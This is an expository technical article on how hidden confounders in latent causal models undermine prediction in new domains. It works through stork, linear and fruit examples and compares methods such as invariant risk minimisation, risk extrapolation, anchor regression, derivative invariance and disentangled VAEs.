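# Hidden confounders in latent causal models and their effect on generalisation to new domains

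## Hidden confounders and why prediction fails in new domains

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that affects two or more others. European countries with more storks tend to have higher human birth rates, an example that *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses to separate prediction from causation. Storks do not cause births, but some third factor, perhaps economic development, probably affects both. In a table that records only storks and births, that factor is a hidden confounder.

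The number of storks still predicts the birth rate fairly well in countries that resemble those in the table. The prediction may be badly wrong in countries with a different pattern of development, even if storks and parents behave the same way there. Machine-learning models trained on hospital records or photographs have the same problem when they are used in a new hospital or landscape. Researchers who study hidden confounders in latent causal models try to determine when a model can recover the hidden cause, or at least predict well without it.

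### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Nᵢ)

A causal model of weather stations might have two equations, one that sets altitude A to a noise term and another that sets average temperature T to a function of A and other local influences. The sign ":=" marks each equation as an assignment, which can't be rearranged like ordinary algebra, because heating a station would not change its altitude. Schölkopf and colleagues compare such data from Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes, P(A), differs between the two countries, but P(T | A) should be nearly the same in both because it describes the physics by which altitude affects temperature. Causal approaches to new domains rely on the hope that mechanisms like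 P(T | A) stay the same when the distribution of causes changes.

The causal graph of an SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Owning a laptop leads people to buy a laptop rucksack, so the arrow runs from laptop to rucksack. Sales figures alone do not show the direction, because a laptop purchase gives as much information about a rucksack purchase as the reverse.

An intervention, written do(X := x), replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into X. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. Observing X = x and setting X = x therefore have different consequences for the other variables.

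A hidden confounder, written U, is an unrecorded variable that directly affects at least two recorded ones, as in storks ← U → births. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) builds on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that any statistical dependence between X and Y has a causal source: X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. If only X and Y are recorded, passive observation is not enough to distinguish these three cases without further assumptions.

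Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the modelled variables share no hidden confounder. For example, a country's chocolate consumption correlates with its number of Nobel prizes. If national wealth drives both, the two variables alone are not causally sufficient, and adding wealth to the model would help. In a structural causal model (SCM), sufficiency means that the noise terms are jointly independent. The noise terms represent everything the model omits, so an omitted variable that enters two equations makes their noise terms dependent.

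The assumption is convenient and very common. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen adopt it unless they state otherwise, and *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) assumes independent noise in its account of how data arise. But in *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of methods for finding causal graphs, Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden call the assumption strong and often inappropriate. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) makes the same criticism.

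### Latent variables behind raw data

The stork and altitude data are columns in a table, but a photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel represents "cow" or "desert". A representation is a function that maps such an input to a shorter list of features. In a learned representation, the features come from training instead of from a human designer. Schölkopf and colleagues model an image as the output of a nonlinear function of the scene's causal variables. These variables are latent because the data set contains only the images.

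A latent SCM is a structural causal model over latent variables. Subramanian, Annadani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Latent Structural Causal Models* that the variables, the arrows between them and the parameters of the equations are all unknown at once. Two kinds of latent variable matter most for prediction. The causal factor S causes the label, while the context factor Z affects the input but not the label. If the task is to name the animal in a photograph, S would be something like the animal's form and Z the landscape behind it. A hidden confounder U is also latent, but it need not affect the image directly. It may show only in how other variables vary together.

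### How a shift in U changes the best prediction

Let X be the input and Y the label. Every case with a given X also has some value u of the confounder, so the law of total probability gives

P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) P(u | X)

and Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(u | X) = P(X | u) P(u) / Σᵥ P(X | v) P(v)

where v runs over all values of U. The factors P(Y | X, u) and P(X | u) describe how Y and X come about. Hold both fixed and change only P(u): the weights change, and P(Y | X) changes with them unless P(Y | X, u) is the same for every u. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, start from the same decomposition. A change of this kind, in P(U) and nothing else, is a latent shift.

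When X is set by intervention, its value gives no information about U, so each value u is weighted by P(u) instead of P(u | X): P(Y | do(X)) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) P(u).

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let U, X and Y each be 0 or 1, and let X have no effect on Y. For instance, U could be the type of region, X "many storks" and Y "high birth rate". Given U, X and Y are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.8 when U = 1 and 0.2 when U = 0. The only difference between the domains is the share of cases with U = 1, which falls from 0.5 in training to 0.1 in the new domain.

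| Probability | Training, P(U=1) = 0.5 | New domain, P(U=1) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| U=1, given X=1 | 0.80 | 0.308 |
| Y=1, given X=1 | 0.68 | 0.385 |
| Y=1, given X=0 | 0.32 | 0.216 |
| Y=1, after do(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Y=1, given X=1 and U=1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In training, U = 1 in four out of five cases where X = 1, so the probability of Y = 1 given X = 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the new domain, U = 1 is rare overall, so X = 1 is weaker evidence for it, and the same calculation gives about 0.385.

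This would not be visible from accuracy alone. The rule "predict that Y equals X" is right 68% of the time in both domains, because X and Y agree with probability 0.68 whatever the value of U. But in the new domain, always predicting 0 is right 74% of the time, and a model that still assigns probability 0.68 to Y = 1 when X = 1 is off by almost thirty percentage points.

The interventional probability P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) also changes between domains, from 0.5 to 0.26. X has no effect on Y, so this probability is just the overall frequency of Y = 1, which depends on U. The effect itself is stable, since do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) give equal results within each domain. In the training domain, a predictor that uses only this null effect does worse than one that uses the correlation, and the difference can be calculated exactly in a linear model.

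The harm from a latent shift depends on how accurately U can be inferred from the input. Observing X = 1 multiplies the prior odds of U = 1 by 4, giving odds of 4 to 1 in training and 4 to 9 in the new domain. If U could be inferred from X with certainty, the prior odds would not matter and P(Y | X) would be the same in both domains.

### New domains and the standard corrections

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. Domain generalisation means training on one or more domains and predicting in another that supplied no training data. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) formalises this as training on labelled samples from N domains and testing on domain N + 1. In domain adaptation, some data from the new domain are available, usually unlabelled. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and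 Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of labelled patients from one hospital and unlabelled patients from a second with a different mix of social and economic groups. The unlabelled data are useful because a change in P(X) can be a clue to a change in P(U).

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) minimises average error on the pooled training data, so it tends towards the P(Y | X) of the training mixture, which is 0.68 in the example. Two standard corrections for data from other domains each assume that one distribution stays fixed.

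Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) does not. The usual remedy is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the new domain. Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) does not. The remedy is to estimate the new label frequencies and reweight the training examples to match. If U is the variable that shifts, the causal graph is U → X → Y for covariate shift and U → Y → X for label shift. A confounder has arrows into both X and Y, so it fits neither graph.

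Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error of each correction under latent shift. Wrongly assuming covariate shift gives an error equal to the change in P(Y | X), which is the sum over u of P(Y | X, u) times the change in P(u | X). They conclude that this error is non-zero whenever a shift occurs. This is a little too strong in general, because the error is zero for any input that completely reveals U. It does hold in the example, where the covariate-shift assumption keeps P(Y | X) at 0.68 when the correct value is 0.385.

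Assuming label shift gives an impossible frequency for Y = 1 in the new domain. In training, X = 1 in 68% of the cases with Y = 1 and in 32% of those with Y = 0. Label shift assumes these rates stay the same, so the overall share of X = 1 could never fall below 32%, but in the new domain it is 26%. Solving for the new frequency of Y = 1 therefore gives −1/6. Even with the true frequency, 0.26, the estimate of P(Y = 1 | X = 1) would be about 0.43.

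If U were recorded in the training data, the prediction would be easy to correct. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that the correction is to multiply each P(u | X) by the ratio of the new P(u) to the old, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Here the products are 0.8 × 0.2 for U = 1 and 0.2 × 1.8 for U = 0, which rescale to 0.308 and 0.692. These weights give a prediction of 0.385. The correction is harder when U is missing, so they use proxies, which are noisy measurements of U.

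### Three places for a confounder

In the stork example, U acts directly on both an observed input and the label. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, illustrate what happens when a graph-finding algorithm assumes causal sufficiency in such a case. Two variables depend on each other, and the algorithm has no third variable to explain the dependence, so it draws an edge between them. If the user then interprets that edge as X → Y, the resulting model makes two errors. It predicts that setting X to 1 would make the probability of Y = 1 equal to 0.68, when the correct value is 0.5. It also treats P(Y | X) as a mechanism, which should stay the same across domains. Algorithms that allow for hidden common causes can leave the ends of the edge undetermined, and Vowels and colleagues describe graphs that use a two-headed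 arrow, X ↔ Y, for a confounded pair. Neither approach shows how to predict Y in a new domain. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, identify a hidden confounder in this position as a central obstacle to predicting outcomes in outside data.

U can also be a common cause of two latent factors. Forks and knives appear together in photographs because somebody has laid a table, but Schölkopf and colleagues note that one would still want a representation to keep them as separate objects. Much work on disentanglement, which aims to give each factor of variation its own coordinate, assumes that the factors are statistically independent. Two independent coordinates cannot match two dependent factors, so a learner restricted to independent coordinates has to distort them, for instance by using one for "laid table" and another for what remains. A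 learner that allows arrows between factors but assumes causal sufficiency can keep fork and knife separate, but it may explain their dependence with an arrow from fork to knife. It will then wrongly predict that removing the fork changes the chance of a knife. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, by Li, Pan and Bareinboim, addresses representation learning without causal sufficiency (the meaning of "non-Markovian" here).

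In the third placement, the hidden confounder affects both a latent factor and the label. In photographs of cows and camels, the country where the photograph was taken influences both the animal and the landscape. Ilse and colleagues draw the country as a hidden confounder of the domain and the label. The domain determines features such as background colour, and the label determines features such as the animal's shape (they treat the label as a cause of the image). Both sets of features help predict the label in the training data, so ERM is likely to use both. A learner that assumes causal sufficiency may also mistake the landscape for a cause of the label. Either way, the classifier is likely to misclassify a cow in a desert. Intervening on the landscape would break its link with the animal, but Ilse and colleagues note that this would mean physically moving a cow to a desert. They instead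 make random changes to the images, such as altering the colours.

Many methods look for features that stay invariant across domains, but the right kind of invariance depends on where the confounder sits in the causal graph. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) gives a clinical example in which symptoms are plain effects of a disease, biomarkers share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond to both the disease and unrecorded severity. For the symptoms, the representation should be independent of the domain given the label, while for the biomarkers, the label should be independent of the domain given the representation. Imposing the symptom condition on the biomarkers forces the representation to drop whatever varies between domains at a fixed label, which Behnam and Wang argue includes the causal signal itself.

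### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the observed distribution determines it, possibly up to some stated ambiguity. The mildest ambiguity is relabelling. If U is a hidden binary variable, the observed distribution does not determine which of its values should be labelled 1, but this does not affect predictions, because they sum over both values.

A worse problem in the binary example is that different causal models can fit the training data equally well and still give different predictions in the new domain. The joint distribution of X and Y in training is 0.34 for (1, 1), 0.34 for (0, 0) and 0.16 for each mixed pair. A model with no confounder, in which X causes Y, produces the same distribution if P(Y = 1 | X) is 0.68 for X = 1 and 0.32 for X = 0. A model where U acts strongly on X (0.95 against 0.05) and weakly on Y (0.7 against 0.3) also produces it. Suppose that X = 1 in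 26% of the unlabelled data from the new domain, which all three models can fit. The original model then gives P(Y = 1 | X = 1) as 0.385, the direct-cause model gives 0.68 and the last gives about 0.64. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

The same thing happens in experiments with images. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) reports a test on coloured digits with a confounder of known distribution. Depending on one setting of the method, the learned confounder distribution was between 0.19 and 0.57 from the true one in Euclidean distance, and the experimenters treat the different solutions as compatible with the observations. Latent SCMs face a more basic obstacle. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) argue that causal variables and their graph cannot be learned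 from passively observed pixels alone. They prove that, under mild assumptions, pairs of images from before and after random interventions are enough.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) calls generalisation to new distributions fundamentally infeasible when confounders are unknown. That seems right for unrestricted shifts, and the three models above support it even for a shift in a single binary cause. But it is too pessimistic when more information is available. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the new P(Y | X) is identifiable for discrete data if the mechanisms stay fixed, U has few enough values and the training domain includes two suitable extra measurements. Prashant and colleagues approximately recover the distribution of U given X with only one extra measurement, or with several training domains instead.

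## A linear model with one hidden confounder: causal prediction against least squares

In the stork example, X had no effect on Y. Suppose instead that X does affect Y, and that a hidden confounder U strengthens the correlation between them. Let U and two noise terms, E and N, be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = U + E

Y = X + U + N

For example, X could be blood pressure, Y a score for later heart damage and U the patient's unrecorded age. An intervention that raises X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the causal slope is 1. Least squares, which is ERM with squared error, gives a slope of Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 3/2. The extra 1/2 comes from U, because patients whose X is one unit above average are, on average, half a unit above average in U, which also raises their Y.

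A predictor bX makes the error

Y − bX = (2 − b)U + (1 − b)E + N

so its mean squared error is (2 − b)² Var(U) + (1 − b)² Var(E) + Var(N). The table gives this for three slopes, in the training domain and in two new domains where one variance rises to 9.

| Domain | Least squares, slope 1.5 | Causal, slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, all variances 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| New, Var(E) = 9 | 3.5 | 2 | 10 |
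| New, Var(U) = 9 | 3.5 | 10 | 2 |

The causal slope removes E from the error but leaves in all of U, so its error does not depend on Var(E). Slope 2 removes U and leaves in all of E, while least squares leaves in a quarter of each variance. Which predictor is better therefore depends on which variable shifts. The causal slope beats least squares only if Var(E) is more than three times Var(U), and in the training domain its error is a third larger than that of least squares. If the new variances were known, a slope of 1.1 after the shift in E, or 1.9 after the shift in U, would beat all three. The error would be 1.9 in both cases.

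A common argument for causal prediction is that, in a linear model, the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error over all interventions on the features, however strong. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) start from that result but point out that it does not cover changes in U. In one of their examples, the causal predictor does worse than least squares for every size of shift in the confounder's mean. The same is true here, because moving the mean of U by t adds t² to the error of the causal slope but only t²/4 to that of least squares.

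### Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

A learner with several training domains can check which relationships stay the same across them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses the example of cows that stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. A classifier that relies on grass needs a different weight for it in each country, unlike one that relies on the animal's shape.

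Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation Φ and a final step w that turns Φ(X) into a prediction. It minimises the total training error under the constraint that the same w is optimal in every training domain. With squared error and no restriction on w, the constraint means that the average of Y at each value of Φ(X) is the same in every domain. This is weaker than requiring the whole distribution P(Y | Φ(X)) to be the same, and *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes it as a proxy for that condition.

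The constrained problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the risk, or average error, in domain e. A zero derivative means that rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in that domain.

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the model's errors across the training domains. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, give two versions. V-REx adds a multiple of the variance of the domain risks to their sum. MM-REx minimises the worst weighted combination of the risks, where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. Negative weights exaggerate the differences between the training domains, so the method trains the model for larger shifts in the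 same direction as those in training.

IRM and V-REx both work well on a test with coloured digits. The label depends on the digit's shape, with a random 25% of labels flipped. Colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training domains, but in only 10% at test. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, ERM scored 17.1% at test, IRM 66.9% and V-REx 68.7%, and the best possible score is 75%. They note that some of these results relied on tuning against the test set.

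The flipped labels in that test have nothing to do with the digit's shape. A hidden confounder removes this convenience, because it makes the unexplained part of Y depend on the causes of Y. The main theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that the noise in Y is independent of the latent causes, and U + N in the worked example is not independent of X. The average of Y at X = x is

x + E[U | X = x], where E[U | X = x] = x · Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E))

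At x = 2, this average is 3 in training, 2.2 if Var(E) rises to 9, and 3.8 if Var(U) rises to 9 instead. The causal effect of X is the same in all three cases, but the mean of U given X differs, so the causal predictor does not satisfy the IRM constraint.

Suppose the two training domains have Var(E) = 1 and Var(E) = 4 and are otherwise identical. The best slopes are then 1.5 and 1.2. No single w is optimal in both domains unless Φ is zero everywhere, so among linear representations exact IRM predicts 0 for every patient. The IRMv1 penalty, summed over the two domains, is 8 at the causal slope but only 1.9 at a slope of 1.24, so it pushes a learner away from the causal slope. If Var(U) and Var(E) changed in proportion, a useful predictor would satisfy the constraint, but its slope would be the least-squares value of 1.5.

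Arjovsky and colleagues included a ten-dimensional hidden confounder in some of their simulations, and report that IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM in every setting, usually by orders of magnitude. Their theorem does not explain these cases, and the two-domain calculation above suggests that the result depends on how the domains differ. IRMv1 also has problems unrelated to confounding. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance and can overfit to spurious features.

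REx fails under different conditions. In the worked example, the risk at the causal slope is Var(U) + Var(N). This is 2 whether Var(E) is 1 or 9, so requiring equal risks identifies the causal slope when only E shifts, even though the mean of U given X changes. If Var(U) rises to 9, the risk at the causal slope rises to 10, and the risks are no longer equal. They also differ if the label noise changes between domains. If the second domain has Var(E) = 4 and Var(N) = 0.25, the causal slope gives risks of 2 and 1.25, while slope 1.5 gives exactly 1.5 in both domains. A strong V-REx penalty would therefore select 1.5, the least-squares slope of the first domain. Krueger and colleagues assume in their theorems that all causes of Y are observed, and they report poor results when noise levels differ between domains.

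### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, an earlier method for linear models, makes an adjustable compromise between least squares and causal prediction. It needs a recorded variable A, the anchor, that no other variable in the model affects. A could be the hospital or the experimental batch. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow A to affect X, Y and the hidden confounder, as long as all the relationships are linear.

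The method divides the prediction error Y − bX into the part that A predicts linearly and the remainder. It then chooses b to minimise

mean of (remainder)² + γ · mean of (part predicted by A)²

When A is a set of domain indicators, the part of the error predicted by A is the mean error in each domain. The penalty therefore applies to domains where the predictions are too high or too low on average. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) explains this and then extends the method to boosted decision trees.

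At γ = 0, the method removes what A explains from both X and Y, then runs least squares on the residuals. At γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows without limit, it approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, which uses only the variation in X that comes from A.

In the worked example, suppose two equally common domains shift the mean of X by +1 and −1, so that X = A + U + E. The anchor slope is then 1 + 1/(2 + γ), which falls from 1.5 at γ = 0 to 1.33 at γ = 1 and 1.14 at γ = 5, approaching the causal slope of 1 as γ grows. If the domains shift the mean of U instead, the slope is 2 − 1/(2 + γ), which also starts at 1.5 but rises towards 2, away from the causal slope. In both cases, the slope moves in the right direction for the kind of shift in the training data.

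Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst mean squared error over a specific set of shifts. These shifts lie in the directions in which A moved the variables during training, and their maximum size grows as the square root of γ. In the first version of the example, γ = 5 protects against any shift in the mean of X up to √5, or about 2.24. A user who expects moderate shifts can choose a moderate γ and avoid the full increase in error that comes with using the causal slope.

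Anchor regression responds only to changes in means between domains. The domains with Var(E) = 1 and Var(E) = 4 have the same means, so the penalised part of the error is zero for every slope, and the method gives the pooled least-squares answer for any γ.

### Equal gradients that are not zero

A condition that uses changes in variance follows from the slope of the error curve. In the worked example, the derivative of the risk with respect to b is

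−2 [ (2 − b) Var(U) + (1 − b) Var(E) ]

At the causal slope, the derivative of the error with respect to the slope equals −2 Var(U). It is negative because a steeper slope would reduce the error in every domain by capturing some of the effect of U. It does not depend on Var(E) or Var(N), so it is the same in all domains that differ only in those variances. For the domains with Var(E) = 1 and Var(E) = 4, the two derivatives are equal only at b = 1. Requiring equal derivatives therefore identifies the causal slope in a case where exact IRM returns zero, and also when a difference in label noise leads REx to a different slope.

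Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, build a method on this condition, which they call derivative invariance. They write the predictor as a representation φ followed by a function with parameters β, and prove that at the causal parameters, the gradient of the expected error with respect to β is the same in every domain. If only one parameter value makes the gradients equal, solving for it recovers the causal parameters despite the confounder.

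The proof needs strong assumptions. The domains may differ only in the noise that enters the features, so U and the noise in Y must keep the same distribution, and the hidden terms must average to zero. The equations must also be additive, by which Bellot and van der Schaar mean that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). For continuous functions, this is the same as being linear. They present the work as an extension of anchor regression to nonlinear models, but the result about causal parameters does not extend to those models.

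If the training domains differ in Var(U) but not in Var(E), the derivatives are equal at slope 2. This slope is not the causal coefficient, but it is the right one for prediction when Var(U) shifts, because its error is 2 whatever Var(U) becomes. Requiring equal gradients removes from the error whichever variable shifted between the training domains. The resulting slope is causal only if the shift was in the features alone.

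Related linear methods have the same property. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose DRIG, which minimises the risk in the domain with the smallest error plus γ times the average excess risk across the domains. With Var(E) = 1 and Var(E) = 4, the DRIG slope is 1.5 at γ = 0 and 1.29 at γ = 1, where it equals pooled least squares, and it approaches 1 as γ grows. The limit is the causal parameter if the features shift enough and neither Y nor the latent variables are shifted directly. DRIG reduces to anchor regression when the domains differ from a reference domain only in their means. Both methods' robustness guarantees assume linear structural models, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out.

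Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, require only two domains with finite variances, and no causal model. Their method moves from pooled least squares towards the coefficients at which the two domains' gradients match. One of their simulations has a hidden confounder of X₁ and Y, a second feature X₂ that is an effect of Y, and a second domain that shifts X₁, X₂ and Y. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but the method's limit is (0.44, −0.92). The limit gives X₂ a large weight, even though X₂ has no effect on Y, because X₂ carries information about the shift in Y.

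### The DIRM objective and its bound

Bellot and van der Schaar turn derivative invariance into a training objective called derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM):

average risk over domains + λ · variance over domains of the gradient of the risk with respect to β

When λ = 0, this objective is ERM, and a large λ forces the gradients to be nearly equal. It has the same form as V-REx, with gradients in place of risks.

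They justify it with a bound on the error in mixtures of the training domains. Let there be n domains, with weights that sum to 1 and are each at least −η. At η = 0 these are ordinary mixtures, and for η > 0 some weights can be negative, as in MM-REx (affine mixtures). If no parameter in β is larger than W in absolute value, then

worst mixture risk ≤ average risk + (1 + nη) · (2W · G + V)

G is the largest gap between one domain's gradient and the average gradient, over all permitted parameter values. V is the largest gap between one domain's mean of Y² and the average. Unlike the result about causal parameters, this bound does not assume additive equations.

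If the training domains have Var(E) = 1 and Var(E) = 4, weighting their risks by −5/3 and 8/3 gives the risk at Var(E) = 9. No weights can give the risk at Var(U) = 9, because U has the same variance in both training domains. The bound therefore covers stronger versions of a shift already present in the training domains, but not this change in U. Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge this limit.

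They also state that when the gradients are equal, the error on every such mixture stays below the training average. This claim ignores V. If Var(N) is 1 in one domain and 2 in the other, the gradients are equal at the causal slope but the risks differ, and increasing the weight on the noisier domain can make the error arbitrarily large.

The neural-network version departs further from the theory. It evaluates the gradients only at the current parameters, whereas the bound takes the worst case over all parameter values. The printed algorithm also penalises differences in the gradients' size but not their direction, and it updates β using only the average risk. Once β has converged, the gradients average to zero across domains. With two domains, they are then equal and opposite, so they have the same size and the penalty is zero. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the penalty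 in a two-domain test could have an effect only while β was still changing.

### Tests on medical data

Bellot and van der Schaar compared DIRM with other methods on three medical tasks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Method | Pneumonia, chest X-rays | Parkinson's disease, speech | Survival, heart failure |
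|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.7 (1) | 62.8 (1) | 75.4 (0.9) |
| IRM | 58.6 (2) | 71.4 (2) | 75.6 (0.8) |
| REx | 57.7 (2) | 72.5 (2) | 75.1 (0.9) |
| DIRM | 63.1 (3) | 72.4 (2) | 77.6 (1) |

The X-rays came from two sources, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a medical centre in Guangzhou. In the two training sets, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases came from the NIH. In the test set only 10% did, so any classifier that had learned to use the source to predict pneumonia would perform poorly. ERM's accuracy fell from 91.6% in training to 52.7% at test. DIRM was less accurate in training, at 84.4%, but reached 63.1% at test. That is 4.5 points better than IRM but only 13 points above guessing.

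The bound covers the reversed test set, at least in its share of NIH cases, because weights of 8 on the 80% set and −7 on the 90% set give 10%. But η is then 7, so the bound multiplies every difference between the training domains by 15 and guarantees little. The conditions for recovering causal parameters also fail, because the training sets differ in how strongly the hospital predicts the diagnosis, and the theory allows them to differ only in the noise that enters the features.

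The result also depends on when training introduces the penalty. When the penalty started after 2 epochs (passes through the training data), DIRM scored 54.1% on the X-rays, below both IRM and REx. Its score peaked at 63.8% when the penalty started after 6 epochs and fell to 58.2% when it started after 12. Across these schedules, REx scored at most 60.6% and IRM at most 59.2%. Bellot and van der Schaar call this sensitivity a potentially significant limitation, because the user has to fix the schedule in advance.

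The heart-failure task is the closest to the worked example. The aim is to predict three-year survival using records from five clinical studies. The experimenters deleted each patient's age, which correlates with survival and with other predictors such as blood pressure and body mass index. They trained on four studies, tested on the fifth and repeated this for each study in turn. DIRM scored 77.6% against 75.4% for ERM, while IRM and REx did no better than ERM. The theory predicts this pattern, but the gain is about two standard deviations, and the studies may differ in many ways besides age.

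In a related check, models were trained on 100 random pairs of heart-failure studies, and the ten most influential features were listed each time. About six features made the list in 80 of the runs with DIRM, compared with about four with ordinary logistic regression.

For Parkinson's disease, the models trained on recordings of numbers, words and sentences and then classified vowel sounds from new patients. DIRM scored almost 10 points higher than ERM but no higher than REx. Each training domain had only 120 recordings, and nobody identified a particular hidden confounder. On the standard image benchmarks VLCS, PACS and Office-Home, DIRM scored within about one point of ERM, slightly higher on two and lower on the third.

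## Image factors that share a hidden cause: disentanglement without assuming independence

Linear methods such as anchor regression take the features as given. With photographs, a model has to learn the features from pixels, and a hidden confounder can distort them before anyone fits a predictor. In a set of fruit photographs, for example, the type of fruit influences colour, shape and size, so these three factors are correlated, but painting an apple green would not change its shape. If nobody recorded the type of fruit, it is a hidden confounder U of the three latent factors.

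With a disentangled representation, a shape classifier could ignore the colour coordinate, so it should cope with a new domain where the shapes usually have different colours. But most disentanglement methods look for independent coordinates, which fails here for the same reason as with the forks and knives.

### The variational autoencoder

Much of this work uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image x into a mean and a variance for each of D coordinates, written h = (h₁, …, h_D). A random draw from that distribution goes to the decoder, which tries to reproduce the image. Training minimises

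reconstruction error + KL( q(h | x) ‖ p(h) )

where q(h | x) is the encoder's distribution for the image and p(h) is a fixed prior, usually independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the first distribution is from the second.

This loss does not determine which coordinates the model learns. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* that an invertible function could scramble the code and the decoder could undo it without changing the reconstruction. Several variants therefore encourage independence more strongly. The β-VAE gives the KL term more weight, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between coordinates. This is not enough in general, even if the true factors are independent. *Position* (2026) cites a proof by Locatello and colleagues that independence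 alone cannot identify the factors. It also cites a later result that an additional observed variable, such as a label or a domain index, can make them identifiable under certain conditions.

### Why independent coordinates miss correlated factors

Suppose half the fruit are apples and half are pears. An apple is red with probability 0.8 and round with probability 0.9, a pear is red with probability 0.1 and round with probability 0.1, and colour is independent of shape within each type. Then 36.5% of all the fruit are both red and round, compared with 22.5% if colour and shape were independent overall. A learner that requires independent coordinates must therefore reject the pair (colour, shape), even though these are the correct factors.

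*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. If the factors are dependent, a VAE with an independent prior can match the data distribution exactly only if its coordinates mix the factors. The paper's example is foot length and body height. Suppose both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. A model with one coordinate for each would generate too many tall people with small feet, and its average log-likelihood per image would be 0.51 below the best possible value. A model with one coordinate for overall size (the sum of the two standardised measurements) and another for proportion (their difference) can reach that value because the sum and the difference are independent, so training favours the mixed coordinates.

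Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see how much correlation between factors affects disentanglement in practice. In one set of images, they made object size correlate strongly with viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on those images, the one with the best disentanglement score had two coordinates that each mixed size and angle, one along the main line of the correlation and the other across it. They separated the factors by using a few labels after training, or by training on pairs of images that differed in only some factors.

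### Disentanglement as a causal property

Suter and colleagues define disentanglement by what happens under intervention, so the factors may be correlated. With U for the hidden confounder and G₁, …, G_K for the factors, their model is

U := N_U

Gᵢ := fᵢ(U, Nᵢ)

X := g(G₁, …, G_K, N_X)

with independent noise terms. No factor causes another, but they can all depend on U. For example, a robot might learn from objects made on a 3D printer that can print certain shapes only in certain colours. Shape and colour are then correlated in the robot's data, but repainting an object would still leave its shape alone.

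The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how well a learned coordinate stays constant when factors other than the one it represents change. For a coordinate meant to represent shape, the calculation fixes the shape, sets the other factors to different values and records the largest resulting change in the coordinate's average. It then averages these largest changes over all shapes, divides by the coordinate's largest deviation from its overall mean and subtracts the result from 1. A score of 1 means that changing the other factors does not change the coordinate's average. Researchers can simulate the interventions using ordinary images if the factors in each image are labelled.

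In a test of five VAE methods, the average IRS ranged from 0.33 for the plain VAE to 0.72 for β-TCVAE. The score also revealed problems that a correlation-based measure did not. One coordinate varied almost linearly with an object's scale and ranked in the top third by mutual information, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness because moving or rotating the object also changed it considerably.

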